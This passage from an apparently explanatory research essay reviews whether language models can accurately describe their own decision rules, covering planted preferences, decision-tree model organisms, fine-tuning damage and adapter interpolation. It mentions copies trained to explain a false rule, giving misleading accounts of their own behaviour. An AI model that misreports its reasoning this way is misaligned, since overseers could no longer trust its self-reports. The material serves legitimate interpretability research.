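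The same approach would work for language models. Freedman and Toni's weighted sum predicted about 80% of their models' unplanted choices on new problems. Fitting other rules to the remaining 20% would show whether those choices are noise or come from a different process.

### Reasons to expect some transfer

Atkinson and colleagues provide probably the best argument for transfer. Their largest model learned to report planted preferences accurately without any training on reports, so it presumably used an existing ability to describe preferences. It would be odd if that ability worked only on preferences added by an adapter. Networks also learn both planted and native preferences by adjusting their weights to fit data, so the difference between the two is partly a matter of who picked the training examples.

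This argument depends on native preferences being in early enough layers for the model to report them, and nobody knows whether they are. A model could also easily answer from common sense instead of consulting its preferences.

Some evidence suggests that the results may not carry over. Models with introspection adapters mentioned a behaviour about a third to a half as often when the original model already had it as when researchers had added it. *The Quine Test* found no reliable benefit, on average, from models' descriptions of preferences nobody had installed. Neither experiment used numerical weights, so neither contradicts Experiment 3, but both make it risky to assume that a reporter will do as well on native preferences as on planted ones.

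### Harder planted cases

Researchers could make planted preferences more like native ones by planting rules that aren't weighted sums. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues did this with decision trees in *Pando* (2026). For example, a model following one tree might buy any car less than five years old, but an older one only if it is red. They trained 720 copies of a small Google model to follow random trees. Each tree used one to four of the ten facts listed about every option.

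Zhong and colleagues scored explanations by whether they helped predict what the model would do next. One language model read ten of the trained model's decisions, with or without its explanations, and wrote a rule. A second language model applied that rule to new cases. The researchers trained some copies of the model to explain their real rule, some to explain a false one, and some only to answer yes or no.

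| What the copies learned to explain | New decisions predicted without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The real rule | 73.0% | 81.8% |
| A false rule | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 76.4% |

The last row is the closest to planting a preference through choices alone, and the explanations made almost no difference. They may have helped a little with rules that used one or two facts, but didn't help with rules that used three or four. This suggests that self-reports may do worse on complicated rules than on weighted sums. However, the model was small, with only 2 billion network weights, and Atkinson and colleagues also got poor reports from small models.

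The planting may have been at fault too. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of these copies and found that learning to answer only yes or no had damaged them. The copies were worse at ordinary conversation than the original model, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. One copy gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. Retraining the copies on pairs of better and worse answers removed much of this damage. One interpretability tool also improved most on the copies whose general abilities had recovered most. Planting can therefore make a test too hard as well as too easy, and results from copies that have lost the habit of explaining themselves are poor evidence about undamaged models.

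Wang and colleagues suggest planting a behaviour and then moving the network part of the way back towards the original. With a low-rank adapter, each layer uses the weights:

W + qBA

Here q is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the adapter's change, BA, to keep. The experimenter looks for a value that preserves both the planted behaviour and the model's general abilities. Some researchers advise against routinely mixing in chat data, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. A sensible experimenter would plant the same preferences in several ways and check whether the accuracy of the model's reports depends on the method.

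Predicting choices in new situations would also be a useful test for a model's own preferences, because it doesn't require anyone to know the true weights or even the form of the rule. Researchers could ask a model to describe in its own words how it chooses, give the description to a second model, and have the second model predict the first model's choices of a kind not used for fitting. For comparison, the second model should also make predictions from common sense alone and from another model's self-description. Cases where the three sets of predictions differ would be the most informative.

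The model that chooses flats by rent shows why the situations should be new. If every flat in a new list costs between £1,500 and £1,575, the rents are all within 5% of one another, so the model always takes the quieter flat. The fitted weights would mispredict about one choice in seven, while the sentence that the original scoring procedure discarded would predict every choice.
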